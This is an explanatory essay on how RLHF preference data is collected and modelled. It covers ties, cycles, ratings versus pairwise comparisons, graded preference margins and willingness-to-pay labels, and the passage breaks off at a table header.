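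Dropping ties can exaggerate small preferences. Suppose 100 annotators compare D and A, and 80 declare a tie, 15 choose D and 5 choose A. Without the ties, D wins 75% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a difference in score of 1.1. The difference would be the same if nobody had declared a tie and 75 annotators had chosen D. Counting each tie as half a win for each response would give D 55% of the wins and reduce the difference to 0.2.

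Bradley describes two ways to include ties in the model. Rao and Kupper add a threshold, so that people state a preference only if they perceive a large enough difference. Davidson makes a tie most likely when two items have equal worth and less likely as the difference in worth grows. Bradley reports that both methods give very similar results. Dropping ties gives the most statistical power for a simple test of whether people prefer one item to another, but a reward model also has to learn how close two responses are.

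Other developers avoid ties by forcing a choice. Thurstone's law also assumes that judges never answer "equal". Lambert notes that a scale with an even number of options, such as the eight-point one in Anthropic's early work, has no middle point for a tie. Forced choices work well if many people judge each pair, because votes on a near-equal pair will split about evenly and the two responses will get similar scores. But most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from one annotator each. If that person has no preference and picks D at random, the record is the same as for a confident choice of D, and only similar pairs elsewhere in the data can correct it.

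### Cycles and disagreement

Comparing four responses in pairs takes six comparisons, which can turn out in 64 ways. Only 24 of these fit a ranking, and the other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over D and D over A. An annotator who has to produce a ranking can't report a cycle, even if separate comparisons would have revealed one.

Some cycles are slips, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that others arise systematically, when different qualities decide different comparisons. An annotator might choose A over B because A's short answer prompts them to check the storage time and they notice B's mistake. They might then choose B over D because B is friendlier and its mistake is easy to miss when both texts are long, and D over A because both are correct and D explains more.

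The Bradley–Terry model allows for slips but not for systematic cycles. With the scores above, the cycle A over B, B over D and D over A has a probability of about 4%, as does the reverse cycle. Hamilton and colleagues show that the two directions are always equally likely under the model, so if annotators produce one direction much more often than the other, no set of scores can fit their choices.

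A group can also produce a cycle when all its members are consistent. Suppose that three annotators rank A, C and D as follows:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D | C |
| 2 | D | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | D |

Two of the three prefer A to D, two prefer D to C, and two prefer C to A. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training brings the predicted probabilities as close as it can to the actual shares, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. Here, the closest fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although each majority is two to one.

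According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a study of the choices AI models make, researchers typically treat cycles as noise around a single ordering. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an alternative, the General Preference Model, which can represent cycles because it scores two responses jointly. A developer who uses it no longer has the single score per response that ordinary RLHF trains a model to increase.

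Pooling can make strong disagreement look like indifference even without a cycle. In one of Bradley's examples, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge preferred the pork from the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the other preferred it in 7 of 10. The pooled data showed no significant preference between the diets, although the judges differed significantly. Thurstone had warned in 1927 that his method was safe only for a group that was not "split in some curious way".

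Complete rankings can reveal that annotators fall into groups with opposing preferences, even when pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose half the annotators rank the responses A, D, C and the other half rank them C, D, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone had ranked the responses at random. But the full rankings show that D always came second, which would be very unlikely by chance. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying different types of annotators requires rankings of at least three responses. Developers lose this advantage if they split the rankings into pairs and pool them.

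When annotators differ in ways that the reward model can't observe, its scores also favour responses that win often over responses that do the most good on average. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, if developers choose pairs uniformly at random, training ranks responses by their average chance of winning. If most annotators slightly preferred B's friendly answer to C's refusal, B would get the higher score even if a few who know that ten days is dangerous strongly preferred C.

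### Order of presentation

The order in which annotators see responses can also affect their choices. In experiments with pairs, researchers often show each order half the time to cancel this effect. Bradley points out that this doesn't cancel it exactly. Suppose that the true odds of choosing A over B are 4 to 1, and that coming first doubles a response's odds. People then choose A 89% of the time when it comes first and 67% when it comes second. The average is 78%, or odds of 3.5 to 1, so A's advantage looks slightly smaller than it is. Showing A first every time would distort the result much more, making the odds look like 8 to 1.

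Presentation order is harder to balance in rankings than in pairwise comparisons. Two responses can be shown in only two orders, but nine can be shown in 362,880, so a developer can at best shuffle them for each annotator. Contrast between responses can also affect how annotators judge them. Thurstone thought that an unusually fine handwriting sample would make the one next to it look somewhat worse, though he expected the effect to be much weaker than for simple sensations such as weight or shades of grey. Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the advantage of being shown first, but a developer can use such a correction only if the data include the order in which each annotator saw the responses.

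## When ratings and rankings of the same responses disagree

If annotators give response A (correct but terse) a 6 and response B (friendly, detailed and wrong) a 2, they should also choose A when they see the two side by side. Developers assume this whenever they turn ratings into pairs to train a reward model. Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption and found that ratings and direct choices gave different results for about 60% of pairs, though most of those mismatches involved ties.

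### The experiment

Bansal and colleagues collected about 5,200 instructions, from everyday questions to narrow language exercises, and generated five responses to each with Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. People judged 500 pairs of these responses. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the pairs and picked the better response or "equal", an option they were told to use sparingly. Four workers judged each response or pair, and the researchers used the answers of three, averaging their ratings and taking the majority choice for each pair.

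GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, did both tasks for about 42,000 pairs. It compared each pair in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as "equal".

The researchers treated the higher-rated response as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. They counted a pair as consistent only if ratings and rankings gave the same result. Suppose three workers rate A 6, 6 and 5, and rate D (correct but long-winded) 6, 7 and 6. The averages, 5.67 and 6.33, both round to 6, so the ratings tie. If most of the workers who see the pair choose A, the pair is inconsistent. Bansal and colleagues describe this rounding for a related test. They probably used it here too, since ratings tied in 41% of the human pairs and unrounded averages would tie much less often.

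### What the 60% consists of

These are the results for the 500 pairs that people judged, as percentages of all pairs:

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: response 1 higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: response 2 higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The methods match in the three cells on the diagonal, which add up to 40.6%. The other cells contain two quite different kinds of mismatch, and adding them up separately gives this breakdown:

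| Result | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in the comparisons only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

If two responses both get a 6 and someone who has to choose prefers one of them, the choice adds detail to the ratings without contradicting them. Bansal and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that about 60% of the data can yield "contradictory preferences" depending on the method. Of all the pairs that people judged, 45% were ties under just one method, and the methods picked opposite winners in only one in seven. When both methods picked a winner, they picked the same one 66% of the time for people and 62% for GPT-3.5.

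But the agreement is still poor. If ratings and rankings were unrelated but each produced ties and wins at the same rates, they would agree on about 33% of the pairs judged by humans by chance, and the actual 40.6% is not much higher. For GPT-3.5, chance would give 38%, compared with the actual 42%. When both methods pick a winner, chance gives 50%. The human figure is 66%, but it is based on only about 208 pairs, so the true value could easily be 60% or 72%.

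### How much agreement to expect

Annotators who use the same method disagree with each other about as much as ratings disagree with comparisons. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority of the other three and found that they agreed 62.7% of the time, counting pairs in which only one side said "equal" as half an agreement. By the same rule, ratings and comparisons agreed 63% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%).

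The two figures aren't quite comparable, so I would not conclude from them that the method makes no difference. The 62.7% measures how often one person agrees with a group of three, while the 63% measures how often two groups of three agree. Two groups should agree more often, since individual errors partly cancel, so the change of method may be part of the reason the second figure isn't higher. A better test would have a second group of workers rate the same responses separately and count how often the two sets of ratings produce the same order, but the paper doesn't report one.

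Bansal and colleagues also had workers see both responses together and rate each from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings put the responses in a different order than the separate ratings did. They infer that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses at once, even if the scale stays the same. That may be right, but any two rounds of judgements on these responses could differ in about 58% of pairs, even if workers saw them the same way both times.

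Differences between people can't explain the GPT-3.5 results, because a single model did both tasks, on a setting that makes its answers nearly repeatable. It was still inconsistent in 58% of pairs. (The paper's introduction swaps this figure with the human one, 59.4%.) GPT-4 was inconsistent in 50% of pairs in a smaller test. However, in a third of GPT-3.5's mismatches, the comparison was a tie but the ratings were not. Many of those ties probably come from the rule that recorded a tie when the model's choice changed with the order of the responses.

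### Later results with AI judges

As of late 2026, no one seems to have repeated the full experiment with human annotators. Several researchers have found similar mismatches in AI judges, and ties play a large part in those mismatches too.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) checked scores on a five-point scale against direct comparisons for 10,800 pairs of responses. The two methods conflicted in 23% to 37% of pairs, depending on the judge, with a tie under only one method counted as a conflict. These rates are well below Bansal and colleagues' 58%, perhaps because the *TrustJudge* dataset had equal numbers of responses at every quality level, so more pairs had an obvious winner. *TrustJudge* attributes the conflicts to coarse scales. But with GPT-4o as the judge, using a finer scale and averaging over its likely scores reduced the rate only from 28% to 23%.

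*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared ratings by the judge Llama 70B with GPT-4's preferences between pairs of responses. Llama 70B gave the preferred response a higher rating in only 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raised this to 92.6%, so the ratings tied in 42.5% of pairs and contradicted GPT-4 in 7.4%.

When a judge gives two responses the same score, it might see no difference between them, or it might see one that the scores don't show. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, provides evidence that the scores often hide a difference. GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs, its scores tied 59.8% of the time, while its direct comparisons tied 3.9% of the time. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the dataset's own quality scores differed.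 When GPT-5 compared those responses directly, it nearly always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

### Which system looks better

The choice of method can also change an evaluation's result. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Judges then compared the picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A win counted as one point and a tie as half a point.

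With people making direct comparisons, Alpaca-7B alone scored 33.9% against DaVinci-003. The reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the advantage of the second system disappeared:

| How people judged | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
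| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

With 553 instructions, the 0.7-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. A developer using human ratings would have concluded that the two systems were equally good, while a developer using human comparisons would have chosen the second system.

The winner did change with the evaluation method in a further experiment, which used smaller reward models and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The system trained on comparisons won by 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 compared responses, and the system trained on ratings won by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated them. The same thing happened when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so the training formula can't be the whole explanation. The system trained on comparisons then won by 47.3% to 45% when responses were compared, and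 the system trained on ratings won by 46% to 42% when they were rated.

This flip is the paper's best evidence that the two methods measure somewhat different things. Random mistakes should mostly average out over tens of thousands of training judgements, and if they did make one system worse, it would be worse by either method. The flip suggests that ratings consistently reward something that comparisons don't, or the reverse. The weakness is that GPT-3.5 supplied the training judgements and also judged the results, so each reward model may have learned GPT-3.5's quirks under one method. The human results don't have this weakness, but they show an advantage disappearing rather than a clear flip.

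### Close calls

The simplest explanation for the mismatches is that many pairs were close, so small errors decided the outcome. All five responses to an instruction came from the same small model, and Bansal and colleagues' data also fit this explanation. The human ratings of the two responses differed by an average of 1.58 points when both methods picked the same winner, but by 1.28 points when they picked opposite winners. Workers who compared the responses also split more evenly over the pairs where the methods disagreed.

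People aren't very consistent even when they repeat the same task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same response as before in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called that response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". This test is stricter than the one behind the 66% above, because a switch to "about the same" apparently counts as a change. Still, it shows that some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons would occur even if the method stayed the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) likewise describes annotators who gave identical responses different scores on different occasions.

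If close calls explain most of the mismatches, the practical harm is limited, because a developer loses little by picking the worse of two nearly equal responses. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that make AI judges look most inconsistent often matter least for ranking systems correctly. But close calls alone don't explain why each method favoured the system trained on its own kind of data.

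### Different qualities stand out

Bansal and colleagues also asked workers to explain their judgements of 100 responses. One instruction supplied a long passage about the video game series Age of Empires and asked for a summary-like answer to "What is Age of Empires". The first response condensed the passage, and the second copied it until it ran out of space mid-sentence. All three workers who compared the two preferred the copy because it contained more information. The workers who rated the responses gave the condensed version a 5 and the copy a 4, and one of them complained that the copy "simply copies the input and is truncated."

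Another instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question that followed many rules about its length and form. Neither response followed all of them. Workers who rated the responses listed the broken rules and gave the longer, more elaborate response a 2 and the plainer one a 4. When workers compared the two responses, two of three chose the longer one, and one of those two called the plainer one "kind of boring in comparison."

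In both cases, the workers who saw one response mostly checked it against the task, while those who saw two looked for what made one more appealing. This is plausible, but different people did the rating and the comparing, so they may have had different tastes. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Its abstract gives the example of annotators who rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy in comparisons, which is nearly the opposite of what happened with these two instructions.

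The evidence is better for AI judges, because researchers can change one feature at a time. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took responses that a judge had not preferred and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judge switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when it compared responses directly, and 9% of the time when it scored each one separately.

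They also gave judges pairs in which both responses followed every formatting instruction, as confirmed by a program, and told them to consider only whether the instructions were followed. The correct result was therefore a tie. Scores tied in 85% to 93% of these pairs, but direct comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%, and the judges often chose the more assertive or wordier response. These results are compatible with Landesberg's, although they seem to show the opposite. Judges are more likely to find a difference when they compare responses directly, which helps when there is a real difference and misleads when there isn't, while scores hide both real and spurious differences. Some of the apparent robustness of scores may also come from their coarseness, since a small change in style has little effect when a judge gives most responses the same score.

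### Preference reversals

Long before language models existed, psychologists found that the way people are asked for a preference can change it. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets worth almost the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but named a higher selling price for the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one.

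Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, while people choosing between bets give the odds more weight. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but asking more for the safer one, was rare. Careless mistakes would have produced a more even mix of the two reversals, so the imbalance shows that people weigh the bets differently when pricing than when choosing.

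The same test would work for ratings and comparisons of responses. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the two methods gave opposite winners in about 71 of the 500 pairs judged by humans. If, in those pairs, the ratings usually favoured, say, the more accurate response and the comparisons the friendlier one, this would be a preference reversal in Lichtenstein and Slovic's sense. An even split would suggest noise. The published table can't be used to tell which is the case, because the labels "response 1" and "response 2" don't correspond to any quality.

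The paper does rule out length as a strong influence. In the comparisons, preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and responses at each rating from 2 to 7 averaged between 45 and 50 words. The paper has no similar analysis for accuracy or tone. The analogy with bets is also loose. It is natural to base a bet's price on its prize because both are amounts of money, but a rating from 1 to 7 has no such link to any one quality of a response.

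### When the same people use both methods

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had annotators rate the two responses to a prompt and then, in the same sitting, choose the better one and state whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The annotators could not declare a tie.

Here the methods agreed far more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the stated preference. For about 93% of the strongest preferences, the two ratings differed by three or four points on the five-point scale. Much of the remaining mismatch again involved ties, since annotators often preferred one of two equally rated responses.

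This suggests that changing the method need not change people's preferences, but the study's design makes agreement between ratings and preferences likely. An annotator who has just given one response a 4 and another a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed the 10% of pairs on which annotators still differed widely. Before this filtering, annotators agreed only moderately on preferences (a weighted kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A fairer test would have the same people rate the responses and compare them in separate sessions a few weeks apart.

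### The case for collecting both

Wang and colleagues argue that ratings and comparisons contain complementary information. They cite 1985 survey research by Alwin and Krosnick, who found that the two methods capture overall preferences about equally well but reveal different aspects of them. On the RewardBench test, their best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7, close to the 93.0 scored by the one trained on helpfulness ratings. Training on the ratings and then on the comparisons gave 93.7, and a final adjustment of the model's parameters raised the score to 94.1.

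To check whether the second round of training helped merely because it was a second round, the researchers repeated it with pairs made from the old ratings. The score was 92.9, so the improvement seems to come from new information in the comparisons. But the comparisons improved the score only when training gave more weight to stronger preferences. Adding them with only the winner of each pair lowered the score from 93.0 to 92.7. These differences are small, and the researchers picked the best of several saved versions of each model by its RewardBench score, so I would not rely much on a few tenths of a point.

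A larger difference appeared when they trained a language model directly with DPO:

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.1 | 55.7 | 8.22 |
| Ratings converted into pairs | 32.6 | 47.7 | 8.61 |
| Direct comparisons | 40.4 | 52.8 | 8.66 |

AlpacaEval and Arena Hard use an AI judge that compares two responses, whereas the judge in MT-Bench gives each response a score from 1 to 10. Direct comparisons were clearly better training data according to AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, but barely better according to MT-Bench. This resembles Bansal and colleagues' finding that systems do better when they are evaluated with the same kind of feedback they were trained on. It is only weak evidence of the same effect, because the tests also use different prompts and MT-Bench has only 160 of them.

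Ratings and comparisons can also be combined. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) propose using cheap thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to roughly separate good items from bad, then comparisons to rank the good ones. For the chicken question, ratings would eliminate B (wrong) and C (a refusal), and annotators would compare only A and D. Comparing B with C would be a waste, since neither can be the best. In simulations, this approach beat the few existing alternatives.

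*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which also combines the methods, provides some support from real annotators. Experts judging aesthetic quality agreed more on the order of items when comparing them than when rating them. The share of ratings at either end of the five-point scale ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another, so the ratings reflected the experts' habits as much as the items.

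Goldberger and Rudi's method assumes that each item has one underlying quality, which ratings and comparisons both measure with some error. This is reasonable if close calls cause most of the mismatches, and collecting both kinds of judgement then reduces the error. But if people value different things when they rate and when they compare, a combined score mixes two standards, and the developer has to decide which matters more. Rating is closer to how people use a chatbot, because users usually see one answer at a time, but someone who sees B without A can't easily tell that its figure of ten days is wrong.

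## Measuring how much better one response is

Suppose an annotator prefers response A, which is correct but terse, to response B, which recommends keeping cooked chicken for ten days. The same annotator also prefers A to a copy of A with one spelling mistake. The training data contain one loss for each, although B could make someone ill and the copy only looks careless. A ranking of all three would put the copy above B, but it wouldn't show that the gap between the copy and B is far larger than the gap between A and the copy.

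### Graded comparisons

On a graded comparison scale, an annotator picks the better response and says how much better it is. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators chose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". The three-step scale of HelpSteer2-Preference, described in the previous section, works the same way.

Researchers don't always use the preference strengths they collect. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic interface that recorded how strongly annotators preferred one response to another. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest available preference and gave all the others equal weight, so the strongest preferences counted no more than the mildest ones they kept.

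Annotators seem to use the scale meaningfully. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted their choice in 80.7% of pairs when they rated one response "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better", where guessing would give 50%. Annotators also agreed with each other more often on the clearer pairs. But as Meta's models improved, annotators gave fewer clear preferences and more "negligibly better" ratings.

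Combining several people's answers loses some of this information. Wang and colleagues averaged the three judgements they kept for each pair and rounded the result. If two annotators call one response slightly better and a third slightly prefers the other, the average rounds to zero. Pairs that rounded to zero made up 22% of the data, and the researchers left them out of training.

### Putting strength into the loss

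Meta changed the Bradley–Terry loss by subtracting a margin, *m*, from the difference in scores:

margin loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(other) − *m*)

One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four answers, from strongest to weakest, and another used 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Wang and colleagues tested margins too, but also tried multiplying the loss by the strength:

scaled loss = −*m* × log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(other))

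Here *m* is 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". Suppose a reward model scores A 2 points above both B and the misspelt copy, and the annotator called A much better than B but only slightly better than the copy. The push is how strongly training moves the two scores apart:

| Loss | A over B: loss | A over B: push | A over copy: loss | A over copy: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
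| Ordinary | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Margin | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Scaled | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

With the margin, A has to score 5 points above B before the loss falls to its ordinary value of 0.13. Scaling the loss has the same effect as including the pair three times in the data. It doesn't set a distance between the scores, and it matters most when the reward model can't fit every pair.

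Meta's gains were small. On a test of helpfulness, the larger margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but overall accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.9%. The larger margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which can cause problems for reinforcement learning algorithms that are sensitive to how rewards are distributed. Meta later dropped the margin, which, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), helped less as the amount of data grew. Lambert notes that developers most commonly reduce graded preferences to a winner and a loser, and that no way of using the strength of a preference has become standard.

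Wang and colleagues found that margins made no difference to a reward model's overall RewardBench score. Scaling raised it by 1.2 points and produced the model that nearly matched the one trained on ratings. They also report that scaling worked best for training a language model directly with DPO, but the results are too close to rank the three methods. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the ordinary loss scored 40.4, margins 41.1 and scaling 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7.

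Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) got better results from margins in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They used DPO to train a small Llama model on data with AI-generated quality scores, then used a larger reward model to judge the results. The version with margins beat ordinary DPO 61.3% of the time and the scaled version 53.7%. The better method may therefore depend on the data and on whether developers are training a reward model or a language model.

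The numbers are also hard to choose. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses equally spaced margins by default, but the annotators' answers give no evidence that "much better" is three times "slightly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a reward model that learns the boundaries from the data, for example how large a difference in scores has to be before "better" becomes more likely than "slightly better". It predicted the annotators' answer to within one level about 85% of the time.

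Chittepu and colleagues avoid numbers by asking which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator would only have to say that A's advantage over B is larger than A's advantage over the misspelt copy. When the researchers derived these answers from the AI-generated scores, the resulting model beat ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time, about as often as the model trained with the scores themselves as margins. The approach also worked when GPT-4.1-mini answered the question directly, but the researchers didn't try it with people.

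Developers might infer the strength of a preference without asking, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by response time, but only within groups, such as one annotator's work, because some people are faster than others. In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry training to perform equally well. The response times were also simulated, so the results don't show how well the method copes with annotators who take breaks.

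### Why order alone can't identify the best model

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers need cardinal data, meaning answers in which the distances are meaningful. In their example, two models answer three prompts:

| Prompt | Better model | Size of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 1, which avoids a critical medical error | 100 |
| 2 | Model 2 | 0.2 |
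| 3 | Model 2 | 0.2 |

Model 2 wins two of the three prompts, so it looks better if every win counts the same. But those two wins add up to an advantage of only 0.4, while Model 1 wins the other prompt by 100, which makes Model 1 better by 99.6 overall.

No method using only ordinal comparisons can always pick the model that the developer would prefer. The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and Model 2 gives the better response to the second. Two developers could agree on both comparisons but disagree about which prompt matters more, so that one prefers Model 1 overall and the other prefers Model 2. Their ordinal data would be identical, so any method would have to pick the same model for both and would be wrong for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two developers would answer all of them identically.

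The theorem matters only if training involves such trade-offs. If one available model gave the best response to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run and found that the loss on 27% of them was higher than at the start. This is consistent with trade-offs, although some of the increase may only reflect poor generalization. The theorem also doesn't establish how often ordinal methods choose the wrong model, or how much worse that model is.

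### Can noisy choices reveal strength?

A defender of ordinary RLHF can reply that real comparisons are noisy, and that the noise contains information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. The Bradley–Terry model uses the share of comparisons a response wins to estimate the distance between the two responses' scores.

Whitfill and Slocum answer that most datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, so nobody can observe how often one response would beat the other. But a reward model also learns from similar pairs, which weakens this objection. If annotators split over many pairs of terse and long-winded answers, the model will score such answers close together even if nobody judged the same pair twice.

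Their other answer is stronger. Bradley–Terry scores reflect how consistently people choose, so if annotators know the correct storage time, A's advantage over B will look about as large as its advantage over the misspelt copy, however often they repeat the comparisons. The scores reflect importance only if people make more mistakes about unimportant differences, but a spelling mistake is unimportant and easy to see.

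*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) adds that a developer has to know exactly how the noise in people's choices depends on the strength of their preferences. In the usual version of Bradley–Terry, the odds that one response beats another depend on the difference between their values. If the odds instead equal the ratio of the values, a response worth 100 beats one worth 10 ten times out of eleven, and on another prompt a response worth 0.1 beats one worth 0.01 just as often. The developer then can't tell from the choices which prompt has more at stake. Choices alone also can't show whether the values people care about follow the first version or the second.

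### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's alternative is to ask annotators for their willingness to pay. An annotator picks the better of two responses and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. A dollar is meant to have the same value wherever it appears, unlike the step from "slightly better" to "better", so an improvement worth $5 should count as much as five worth $1.

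Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such judgements. The prompts and responses came from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's published data. The annotators estimated that each item took about 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison, which is little extra time for the added information if they are right.

One high value, 6.34, was for a question about common data structures, where the rejected response was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A low one, 0.13, was for two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one of which was more formal and informative. These values look sensible, but the annotators didn't actually pay, and some instead judged each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. To make the answers comparable, the researchers divided each annotator's values by that person's standard deviation. In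 a small separate test, the annotators' labels matched about 67% of the time. Someone who believes response B's claim of ten days might also offer to pay for B.

To train on the amounts, they replace the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error, where *w* is the amount:

loss = (*r*(preferred) − *r*(other) − *w*)²

Unlike Meta's margin, *w* is an exact target, so the loss also rises if the scores are too far apart. Whitfill and Slocum adapted this loss to DPO, called the result cardinal DPO (CDPO), and used it in three experiments.

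In the first, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts. They gave a choice and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured a model they liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3% (these add up to more than 100% because both methods counted as right when annotators liked the models equally).

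This is the best evidence in the paper, because the annotators' overall choice was a separate judgement. But annotators who have just priced three differences may choose a model by adding up the prices. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results, which makes the size of the advantage less certain.

The second experiment replaced people with a reward model that supplied exact differences in quality. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. This shows how useful exact information about strength of preference would be, but people's answers are much less accurate.

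In the third, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human data:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response favoured | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

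CDPO did better on important differences and worse on style, as the theory predicts, but the gains are modest and the paper gives no margins of error. The Arena-Hard gain, which Whitfill and Slocum describe as almost 55% more wins, is only 2.1 percentage points. The scores in the first row are close to chance, and they changed greatly with a setting that controls how far training can move the model. At one value, CDPO scored 65% and DPO 50%, while at another both scored 34%. CDPO never scored below DPO on this measure, but the setting sometimes affected the score more than the kind of label did.

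### The claim of 56% lower error

Whitfill and Slocum also report that CDPO predicted willingness to pay on held-out pairs with 55.9% lower squared error than DPO. They infer that the amounts contain information about strength of preference that Bradley–Terry training misses. The comparison gives CDPO an advantage, because they trained it on the amounts to minimise this same error and trained DPO without them.

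Squared error also penalises a model for using a different scale. Suppose the true amounts for three pairs are 1, 2 and 6. A model that predicts 2, 4 and 12 gets the proportions right, but its average squared error is 13.7. A model that predicts 3 for every pair doesn't distinguish larger improvements from smaller ones, but its error is only 4.7. The researchers adjusted the spread of the amounts to match typical Bradley–Terry scores, which reduces this problem but doesn't make the training goals the same.

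They argue that the two errors would be similar if the amounts were only noise. But a model trained with squared error learns to predict values near the average when it can't predict the amounts, while DPO keeps pushing scores apart. CDPO could therefore have a lower error even if the amounts added no information beyond the choices.

A fairer test would first rescale DPO's predictions to fit the amounts as well as possible, or use a measure that ignores scale. Kaufmann and colleagues propose one, the Pearson distance correlation, which measures whether pairs with larger true differences also have larger predicted differences. Another useful control would shuffle the amounts among the pairs, keep the winners unchanged and train CDPO again. If the error stayed nearly as low, the amounts would not be the reason for the improvement.

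### How much worse the chosen model can be

Zhao and colleagues show how much a developer can lose by relying on rankings alone. They treat a language model as a collection of strategies learned in initial training, and later training as choosing which strategy to use for each prompt. A model can't recognise the ideal strategy for every prompt, so it has to use the same one for many of them.

In the paper's simplest example, a model must choose one of three strategies and use it for all three questions. The table uses values that fit this example. Each strategy gets a point for every other strategy it beats on a question. This voting rule is called the Borda count, and standard RLHF effectively follows it.

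| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Points |
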